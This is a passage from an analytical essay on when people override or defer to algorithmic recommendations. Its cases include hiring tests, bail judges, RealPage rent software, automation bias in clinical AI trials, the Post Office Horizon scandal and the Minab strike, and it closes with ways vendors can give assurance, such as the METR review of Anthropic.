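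A manager whose rate of exceptions to the test was one standard deviation (about ten points) above the average hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better people. Exceptions also seem to have cancelled much of the benefit of testing. With testing, employees stayed about 25% longer at locations with an average exception rate, but only about 9% longer where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

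Managers sometimes later hired applicants they had passed over, which allowed a more direct comparison. Greens hired in a later month stayed about 14% longer than the reds managers had first preferred. They stayed only 4% longer than yellows, a difference that could have been due to chance. Managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for better work, because exceptions were not associated with higher output per hour in the firms that measured it.

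The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had refused the job would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less often. The managers also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they generally did not supervise the people they hired. A manager who works with new employees every day, or who hires for more complex jobs, might overrule a test more wisely.

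### Inspectors and judges

Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, found a similar problem among restaurant inspectors. A city department gave its inspectors lists of restaurants to visit, drawn from the inspectors' own rankings, a simple average of each restaurant's past violations, and a machine-learning model that also used Yelp reviews. In an earlier draft, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) report that the algorithms picked restaurants with over 50% more violations than those the inspectors chose, and that the simple average did nearly as well as the complex model.

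The inspectors were half as likely to visit a restaurant that an algorithm had recommended as one they had ranked highly themselves. They might have had good reasons to override the algorithm, such as saving travel time or checking restaurants that were overdue for a visit, but the researchers found little sign that the overrides achieved any of these aims.

Dislike of algorithms is an unlikely explanation, because the department chose not to tell the inspectors that algorithms had produced the recommendations. As a result, nobody told them why the unfamiliar names on the list deserved a visit either. The department had better predictions, but nobody vouched for them and the inspectors were free to ignore them. A sponsor might have persuaded some inspectors by showing them how many violations each method found, though the pilot did not test this.

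Averages can hide a few people who override well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of American bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Taking away everyone's right to override would have improved most judges' decisions but made the best judges' decisions worse. An organisation that records overrides and their outcomes could treat the two groups differently, provided each person has made enough overrides to distinguish skill from luck.

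### Information that the tool lacks

The best reason to override a tool is to use information it does not have, but people often do this badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025), Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong propose that people tend towards "naïve advice-weighting", which means they average their own prediction with the algorithm's using weights that stay the same from case to case, whether or not they know something the algorithm does not.

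Suppose a shop's software predicts sales of 100 ice creams a day, and the manager always orders the midpoint between its prediction and hers. On an ordinary day she predicts 120 and orders 110, but the shop sells 100. The next day there is a festival, which the software's data doesn't include. She correctly predicts 200 but orders only 150. Always using the midpoint gives the software too little influence on the first day and too much on the second. She should instead start from the software's prediction and change it only to allow for something it has left out.

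To override a prediction well, an employee has to know what the software has left out. For example, the software may predict sales of 200 ice creams on a day when she expects a festival to add another 100. If the vendor keeps the inputs secret, she cannot tell whether the prediction already includes the festival. If it does, and she adds 100, she will have 100 ice creams too many. A vendor can solve this by publishing a list of inputs while keeping the weights secret, and a sponsor can insist on such a list before giving staff the right to override.

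Employers may also have reason to let people override a system even if they do it somewhat badly. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, presents a theoretical model of an employer that wants its staff to keep gathering information. The AI may make choices that suit the employer better, but people who never get to decide have less reason to make the effort. If the shop manager could not change the order, she might stop checking the date of the festival. The employer therefore sometimes does better by giving people the final decision, but it has to weigh their extra effort against their mistakes.

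### RealPage and the cost of refusing

In the examples so far, an employer decided how much freedom its staff had to override the system. The US government accused one vendor, RealPage, of discouraging its customers from overriding its recommendations. RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest American provider of software that recommends rents for blocks of flats. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants the following January.

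The government's main accusation was that landlords who should have been competing shared confidential data through RealPage, whose software used it to align their prices. The complaint (Federal Register, 2025) also alleged that two RealPage products made recommendations easy to accept and "more difficult and time-consuming to decline", that RealPage pushed customers to turn on automatic acceptance, and that its pricing advisers acted as a check on property managers. According to PBS, the government alleged that rejecting a price often took several steps, including a conversation with an adviser who could "stop property managers from acting on emotions".

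Overrides matter for competition because they let a landlord undercut the recommended rent. Suppose software recommends $2,000 a month to two landlords, each with 100 similar flats, 95 of them let at that rent. If neither overrides the recommendation, the rent stays at $2,000. If one cuts its rent to $1,950 and fills its building, partly with the other's tenants, its monthly income rises from $190,000 to $195,000. If the other then matches the cut and wins its tenants back, each has 95 tenants again and an income of $185,250, which is less than at the start, while every tenant saves $50 a month.

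A landlord who judged this software by its revenue would see a good track record, but could not tell whether the software predicted demand well or simply kept rivals from undercutting each other. In the second case, the money would come from tenants. A high acceptance rate would be no better evidence, since a manager who must argue with an adviser to save a tenant $10 may not bother.

RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), the company called the government's claims "devoid of merit" and said the lawsuit scapegoated technology that helped competition.

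The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that RealPage may not stop customers from overriding a price or make it harder for them to do so. If a feature accepts prices automatically, each landlord has to set the feature's limits individually. RealPage also has to stop using rivals' confidential data to calculate a landlord's prices, with narrow exceptions, and may train its models on such data only if they are at least a year old and do not come from current leases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

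A federal judge in North Carolina approved RealPage's settlement with the Department of Justice in May 2026 (Dixon (2026), *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing and that the state of North Carolina was continuing its own case. In October, a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements of a separate class action by renters (Monterose (2026), *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). According to the official settlement website, the companies that settled with the renters also deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*).

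The allegations about overrides therefore remain unproven. The law firm Taft argues in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that landlords can carry on mostly as before. But the settlement does treat the ease of refusing a recommendation as a vendor's design choice that a court can supervise, though landlords can still choose automatic acceptance themselves.

### A fair trial or mere compliance

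A mandate can produce use without a trial, as it did at a Chinese medical device company. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026) gives the company the pseudonym MedTech Corp. It had built an AI assistant for tasks such as market research and sales preparation, but hardly anyone used it. In March 2025 the chief executive's office ordered all employees outside the production line to make at least 200 queries a month. Those who made fewer than 180 got a warning the first time and a 200-yuan fine for repeated failures.

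Many employees made exactly 200 queries, often in a rush at the end of the month. In July the company halved the target, and many then made exactly 100, though they repeated themselves less and asked more questions related to their work. Sales staff who made more queries in total tended to sell less, while those who made more work-related queries tended to sell more. These are only correlations, and people with poor sales may have had more time for pointless queries. But the quota did waste time. If a pointless query takes two minutes, 200 of them take nearly seven hours.

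MedTech's mandate counted queries, which employees could submit without learning whether the assistant was any good. At the education company, each forced use was a booking for a real student, and the salespeople could see whether a sale followed. They could not choose easy or hopeless cases for the tool, and a comparison group showed what would have happened without the mandate.

The education company's mandate also had an end date. When it ended, some salespeople in the forced group used the algorithm much more than before, while at least one reduced its share of their bookings by 42 percentage points. Their managers could see whom the trial had persuaded, because the others were free to stop. MedTech's managers couldn't tell this from query counts, because an employee who found the assistant useless and one who had never seriously tried it could both record 200 queries.

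A sponsor in a hospital cannot copy the education company exactly, because doctors must be able to reject a dangerous recommendation even during a trial. The sponsor could instead require doctors to consult the tool for every patient and give a brief reason for each override. The sponsor would have to promise not to use those reasons against them, and keep that promise even when an override turned out badly. Otherwise doctors would follow recommendations they believed were wrong, as the loan officer did, and the trial would record their agreement as a success for the tool.

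## Why users defer to outputs they cannot explain

Unlike a doctor who follows a recommendation she believes is wrong, some users follow recommendations without forming their own view. These users show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in clinical decision support.

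Automation bias can lead people to make commission errors or omission errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses the first term for following wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and the second for failing to act because the system did not prompt them. With Epic's first sepsis model, a doctor could make a commission error by giving antibiotics after a false alarm, and an omission error by assuming that a patient without an alert was well.

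Omission errors are often harder to guard against because there are more cases to check. In every 1,000 stays at Michigan, the model flagged 181 patients, of whom 22 developed sepsis. Another 44 developed it among the 819 patients the model did not flag. Staff would have had to review about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, compared with about 19 unflagged patients.

### Why people stop checking

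People check outputs less when checking takes more effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify.

Attention also fades when errors are rare. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed overreliance to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). In a 2005 visual search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Someone who reviews the output of a very accurate system is also looking for errors that rarely appear.

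Fear of blame can stop users from overriding a recommendation, and it can also stop them from checking it. Not checking is more comfortable, because a user who finds a possible error has to either ignore it or take a personal risk by acting on it.

People may also stop checking a system's output once it matches their own judgment. Suppose a loan officer rejects an applicant because of his missed payments, and a scoring system rejects him because it has mixed up his debts with someone else's. The officer has no reason to investigate, since the results match. Her decision may be right, but the same fault will produce wrong decisions about other applicants. If the vendor keeps the inputs secret, she could not find the fault even if she looked.

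*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion makes people scrutinise its reasoning less. The paper's own experiment tested which adviser people prefer when the advice and the reasons diverge. The 121 participants saw eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family, with replies from three AI advisers. Each adviser's replies depended on the participant's answers to a questionnaire about values.

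| What the adviser recommended | Reasons it gave | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| The option that fitted the participant's values | Based on the participant's values | 31% |
| The option that fitted the participant's values | Based on a competing value | 29% |
| The opposite option | Based on the participant's values | 40% |

Participants evidently wanted more than agreement, at least when they could compare three replies side by side. But the dilemmas had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether people would notice bad reasons behind good advice. Decision-support systems also typically offer only one recommendation, often without reasons.

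Park and colleagues later let participants refuse AI help with new tasks. Participants refused 12% of the time when the AI would only advise them and 38% of the time when it would act for them, so they were warier of handing over a decision than of asking for advice. A user who accepts every recommendation has in effect handed over the decision, but may not feel the same wariness because the system is officially only an adviser.

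### When checking is worth the effort

Even an attentive user may have good reason to stop checking. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of errors that a check catches, *L* the loss from an uncaught error, and *c* the cost of a check. Without checking, the expected loss per recommendation is *eL*. With checking, it is *c* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking therefore pays only if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

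Suppose an insurance clerk reviews the payouts that a system recommends. Each check costs £4 of her time and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs the insurer £500. Checking saves the insurer money if the system is wrong more than 1% of the time.

| Error rate | Expected saving from a check | Does she check? | Errors in 1,000 payouts | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £20.00 | Yes | 50 | 10 |
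| 2% | £8.00 | Yes | 20 | 4 |
| 0.9% | £3.60 | No | 9 | 9 |
| 0.1% | £0.40 | No | 1 | 1 |

When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.9% and the clerk stops checking, uncaught errors rise from four to nine per 1,000 cases, even though the system makes fewer than half as many errors. The clerk is still right to stop if only the insurer's costs matter. The total falls from £6,000 for 1,000 checks and four uncaught errors to £4,500 for nine uncaught errors.

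The clerk can check too little when someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose each error costs the insurer £500 and a policyholder another £2,000 that the insurer never repays. The total loss is £2,500, so checking is worthwhile overall at any error rate above 0.2%. If the clerk counts only her employer's losses, she will still stop checking once the error rate falls to 1%.

She may also be wrong about the error rate. Her estimate comes from past checks, and once she stops checking, she has no way to notice a change. If an update raises the error rate from 0.9% to 5%, the insurer could lose £25,000 on the next 1,000 payouts while she still relies on the old record.

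Secrecy makes checks less effective. If the system shows which documents and figures it used, a clerk can compare them with the claim. If it shows only an amount, she can judge only whether the amount looks reasonable, which might catch 30% of errors instead of 80%. Checking would then be worthwhile only if the system were wrong more than about 2.7% of the time. She would stop checking a system that is wrong 2% of the time, and 20 errors in 1,000 claims would get through instead of four.

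The harm from secrecy depends on what else the user can see. A doctor can examine a patient and a shop manager can count the stock, whatever the vendor hides. A clerk who has no such check needs the facts behind each recommendation, but not the model's weights.

### Trials with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by knowingly giving people wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly gave them either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. Physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the course had not fully protected them. The trial does not show whether flawed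 advice was worse than no advice, because the comparison group had error-free help.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

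Ten correct suggestions are weak evidence of accuracy. Even a system that is wrong a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right. The radiologists may have relied more on the product's apparent pedigree than on this short record. Either way, when the product became unreliable, most of them did not notice in time to keep its errors out of their readings.

A trial of a real system that made few errors was more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the system's output was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings. By the study's strict definition, adopting a wrong output did harm in 12 readings, or about one for every ten wrong outputs. The pathologists could check the output against tissue images, which probably helped them catch errors. They also knew they were in a trial, and people may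 check less carefully in routine work.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, found that clinicians, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. By contrast, the 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues mostly relied on their own judgement. They were specialists classifying images, so they may have found wrong advice easier to recognise.

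### Whether users lose their skills

People who use a system every day may become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, then randomly assigned patients to days with the tool on or off.

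In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of colonoscopies on days without the tool. The six-point fall has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other changes could explain part of the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, doing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. On days with the tool, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which was also below the original rate. Their own searching may have worsened too much for the tool to make up for it, or the workload or mix of patients may have lowered detection on all days. Adjusting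 for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused it.

If the tool did cause the fall in detection, that effect also distorts trials of such tools. A trial that compared only days with the tool and days without it would suggest that the tool raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although the doctors had found more adenomas before they used it. To avoid this mistake, a hospital needs to measure its staff's performance before it switches a system on.

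*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using a similar tool, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the tool | After its removal |
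|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the tool. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the tool when the researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish doctors may have developed a habit of searching less carefully, which would disappear once they stopped using the tool altogether. But the Norwegian results are not precise enough to rule out a lasting fall of about five points among experienced doctors.

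A temporary lapse matters too, because doctors who have come to rely on a tool have to work without it immediately if it fails for a day. If detection fell by six percentage points, six more patients in every 100 would leave with an undetected adenoma.

### Horizon and the Post Office

An organisation can defer to a computer system even when the people affected keep objecting. The UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Horizon recorded accounts and made no recommendations, but the Post Office treated the shortfalls it showed as proof that money was missing. The Post Office demanded repayment from subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

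In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs could create false shortfalls and that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust. In 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds of convictions.

The errors lasted so long partly because subpostmasters, who had every reason to check for them, could not see the records that would have revealed a bug. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and the Post Office resisted disclosing it when subpostmasters sued. The Post Office could have investigated, but it had little to gain, because subpostmasters had to repay a false shortfall just like a real one. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

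Together, the complaints formed a track record of failure. But helpline staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems, so they could not know that others had similar evidence. Automation bias is only part of the explanation, since some people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about bugs while the prosecutions continued.

### The disputed case of Minab

On 28 February 2026, American missiles struck a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the US military still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility (Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

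Staff entered the site, among other potential targets, into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and recommends weapons. The system also uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that some staff at US Central Command had relied too much on Maven's AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. If this account is right, they made an omission error by treating the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence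 that its software was at fault.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) puts more emphasis on human error. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The two accounts are compatible, since people could have supplied the outdated intelligence and then relied on software to catch it.

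The investigation found other reasons nobody caught the mistake. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left staff less time to finalise targets. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the planning that had once taken hours, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. One analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Pentagon had not released its report by late September 2026, so the public cannot judge how much overreliance on Maven contributed.

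Palantir has since added features that re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. These features may catch errors that people miss, but they also give users more reason to assume the software has done the checking. A vendor can reduce this risk by telling users plainly what its system does not check.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to make users record their own answer before they see the system's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions before seeing answers from CORA, an AI assistant that cites medical sources. They then judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

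Physicians who had first answered a question correctly sometimes gave up that answer when CORA was wrong. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 cases when at least one did. These numbers are small, and supportive sources were not assigned at random, so harder questions may account for some of the difference. The physicians also rejected some correct advice. CORA was right about 88% of the time on 192 of the questions, so they might have done slightly better by always following it.

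In the radiography experiment reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, participants gave a first reading before seeing the AI's feedback. The feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. On these figures, the feedback would improve participants' overall accuracy unless the AI was wrong almost three-quarters of the time.

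The evidence that the order itself matters is weaker. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first opinion or a second. Deciding first also takes time. Five extra minutes on each of 50 cases a day adds up to more than four hours, which may be all the time the system was supposed to save. But it also gives the customer a record of how accurate its staff are on their own, which would reveal any loss of skill.

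Showing uncertainty can direct users' attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Its recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a margin of error of about six points.

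The trial cannot show which cue helped, and a real system would be wrong much less than half the time. But checking only selected cases can save money even when checking every case does not. Suppose a warning light flags six of the nine errors that the insurance system makes in 1,000 payouts, along with 60 correct payouts. Checking these 66 cases costs the clerk £264 and catches about five errors, which saves roughly £2,400.

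The ratings in the trial came from three other AI models, so the customer would pay for three extra ratings of each recommendation. A vendor's own confidence score would be cheaper, but it could miss the same errors as the main model. Users may also stop checking anything with a green light, including the three errors that the insurer's warning missed. People can also easily misread a display of uncertainty, as the hospital planners did in the scheduling experiment.

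Planting known errors keeps users alert by making errors less rare. Airport security services do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage and telling screeners whether they spotted them. If the insurer planted 20 false payouts in every 1,000, checking would become worthwhile for the clerk at an error rate of 0.9%, provided she lost more than £25 for each planted error she missed. The insurer could also use the results to measure what share of errors she catches, which it cannot do from ordinary records if nobody discovers the errors she misses.

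However, her 1,000 checks would cost about £4,000, and the seven real errors they caught would save the insurer about £3,600. Planting errors is therefore worth the money only if the insurer also cares about the policyholders' losses. Planted errors can also make users think the system is worse than it is and start rejecting good recommendations. A hospital would have to use past cases or stop every planted error before it reached a patient.

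An audit should cover accepted recommendations as well as overrides. Suppose a user is right in 80% of yes/no cases and a tool is right in 90%, but the same cases tend to be hard for both, so both are wrong in 6%. They then agree in 82% of cases, including six of every ten that the tool gets wrong. An organisation that reviews only overrides would miss those six errors. Reviewing a random 300 of the cases in which they agree would find about 22 errors.

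At 20 minutes a case, this 300-case audit would take an expert 100 hours. If only one in 1,000 accepted recommendations was wrong, the sample would probably contain no errors. For a system that raises alerts, the auditors also have to sample cases without an alert, or they will miss the omission errors. They should reach their own conclusion before they see the system's output or the user's decision, because auditors can defer to a machine as easily as anyone else.

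## How a vendor can give assurance without giving away the model

An audit finds errors in a system a customer already uses, but a customer deciding whether to buy one needs evidence earlier, when only the vendor has it. Good vendors should supply that evidence without being asked, according to the argument Grossman and Milgrom made in 1981.

Suppose that tools are worth between $0 and $100,000 to a customer, with every value equally likely, and that customers pay what they expect a tool to be worth. If no vendor proves what its tool is worth, every tool sells for $50,000, so vendors whose tools are worth more than that gain by proving it. The remaining tools are then worth $25,000 on average, so vendors whose tools are worth more than $25,000 now gain by proving it too. This repeats until only the vendor with the worst tool stays silent, a process that economists call unravelling.

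Unravelling stops early if proof is expensive. Suppose proof costs $20,000 and the vendors that stay silent are those whose tools are worth less than *t*. Customers pay *t*/2 for a silent vendor's tool. A vendor whose tool is worth exactly *t* breaks even on proof, so *t* − 20,000 = *t*/2 and *t* = $40,000. Customers then can't tell a tool worth $39,000 from a worthless one. If half the customers can't judge the proof and pay the same with or without it, proof raises revenue by only half as much, and *t* rises to $80,000.

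Customers may also overestimate products whose vendors disclose little. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), participants playing sellers often hid low quality, and those playing buyers overestimated the quality that was hidden. Even a suspicious customer may stay because switching is too expensive. If a better tool is worth $40,000 more but retraining staff and reconnecting records costs $50,000, the customer will keep the current vendor. Epic's first sepsis model was free, so doubts about it could not lower its price.

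### Local trials and partial disclosure

The easiest way for a vendor to give assurance is to combine a silent-mode trial on the customer's own cases with a list of the model's inputs, its prediction target and the vendor's earlier test results. The trial measures the system's accuracy at that site. The customer can use the list to design the trial, for example by leaving out predictions made after a doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

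A rival who reads the list of inputs learns which facts are worth collecting but not how to weigh them. The trial can reveal more, because a customer who records enough inputs and raw probabilities can reconstruct a simple model. To reduce this risk, the vendor can return only coarse scores and forbid reconstruction in the contract. It knows who the customer is, so it can sue if the customer breaks the contract.

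Customers do most of the testing, and they repeat each other's work. A hospital with 1,000 patients a month, 2% of whom deteriorate, needs five months to see 100 patients deteriorate, while ten similar hospitals together need about two weeks. Hospitals can pool their results only if their contracts let them share their findings, which Epic's customers could not freely do. Pooling hides differences between hospitals, so each should still check that its own results are not far from the average.

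A trial can mislead the customer if the vendor has already seen the answers. If a customer gives a vendor 500 past cases to configure the system and then tests it on the same 500, the results will make the system look better than it is. The vendor's list of inputs could also be wrong. A lender that has been told a model ignores postcodes can submit the same application with two different postcodes. The list is wrong if the score changes, but even if it doesn't, the model may still use postcodes for other applicants or use something closely related to them. To rule that out, the lender would need someone to inspect the model itself.

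### A reviewer who sees the secret

An outside reviewer can examine a model under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions. Such a reviewer could resolve some disputes quickly. For example, Bamboo Health reported 75% precision for its overdose model, and outsiders could not tell whether an unusual sample explained the figure. A reviewer with access to the data could count the deaths in the calculation and publish the answer.

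A recent review of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, shows how much a vendor can keep hidden. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the company is improving its models and how much of the speed-up comes from AI itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the review for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, though Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive.

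METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The benchmark evidence that remains public is too imprecise to narrow that range. METR's main analysis of it gives 1.9, other reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Readers who want a narrower range have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see,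 and METR admits that they must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

Anthropic probably did not redact the evidence to avoid METR's conclusions, since Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that many of them matched his own. He accepted in the same post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This is the copying defence again, and readers can't test it without the redacted pages.

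The review told the public something outsiders could not have found out. In August, Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa explains that METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic had thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but it was much less informative than "roughly two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low but says Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

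### Who chooses the reviewer, and who pays

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A company could withdraw both. METR has nevertheless published unwelcome findings, which makes its approval more believable. In May 2026, for example, it wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

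Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026), but it still chooses the evaluators. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish (carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Anthropic has since set up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish, while those in the upper two can publish without it and publicly challenge redactions.

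The reviewer's right to publish matters because a vendor can otherwise discard bad reviews. Suppose half of all tools are sound, and a reviewer passes 90% of sound tools and 20% of unsound ones. A pass then raises the probability that a tool is sound from 50% to 82%. If each vendor secretly hires three such reviewers, whose errors are independent, and shows customers only a pass, 49% of unsound tools will receive at least one. Seeing a pass then raises the probability to only 67%. Customers can prevent this by asking vendors to announce each review before it starts.

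Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a field experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show how much of the improvement was due to payment alone.

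Hospitals could copy this by paying into a common fund. A review as large as METR's takes about half a person-year. At $200,000 a year per person, it would cost about $106,000, or $145 for each of the 731 hospitals that were using Epic's second sepsis model in 2025. Reviewing a sepsis model takes a competent statistician and a doctor, who are easier to find than reviewers for the most advanced AI systems. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cites an interview in which METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it has struggled to hire enough researchers.

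### Refunds and payment by results

A vendor that wants to reveal nothing about its model can offer a refund guarantee instead. Suppose a customer pays $100,000 a year for a tool that costs the vendor $60,000 to supply. The vendor could promise to refund the whole fee if the tool is wrong in more than 30 of 200 cases that the customer picks at random and an expert both sides accept checks.

| Share of recommendations that are right | Chance of a refund | Vendor's expected profit |
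|---|---|---|
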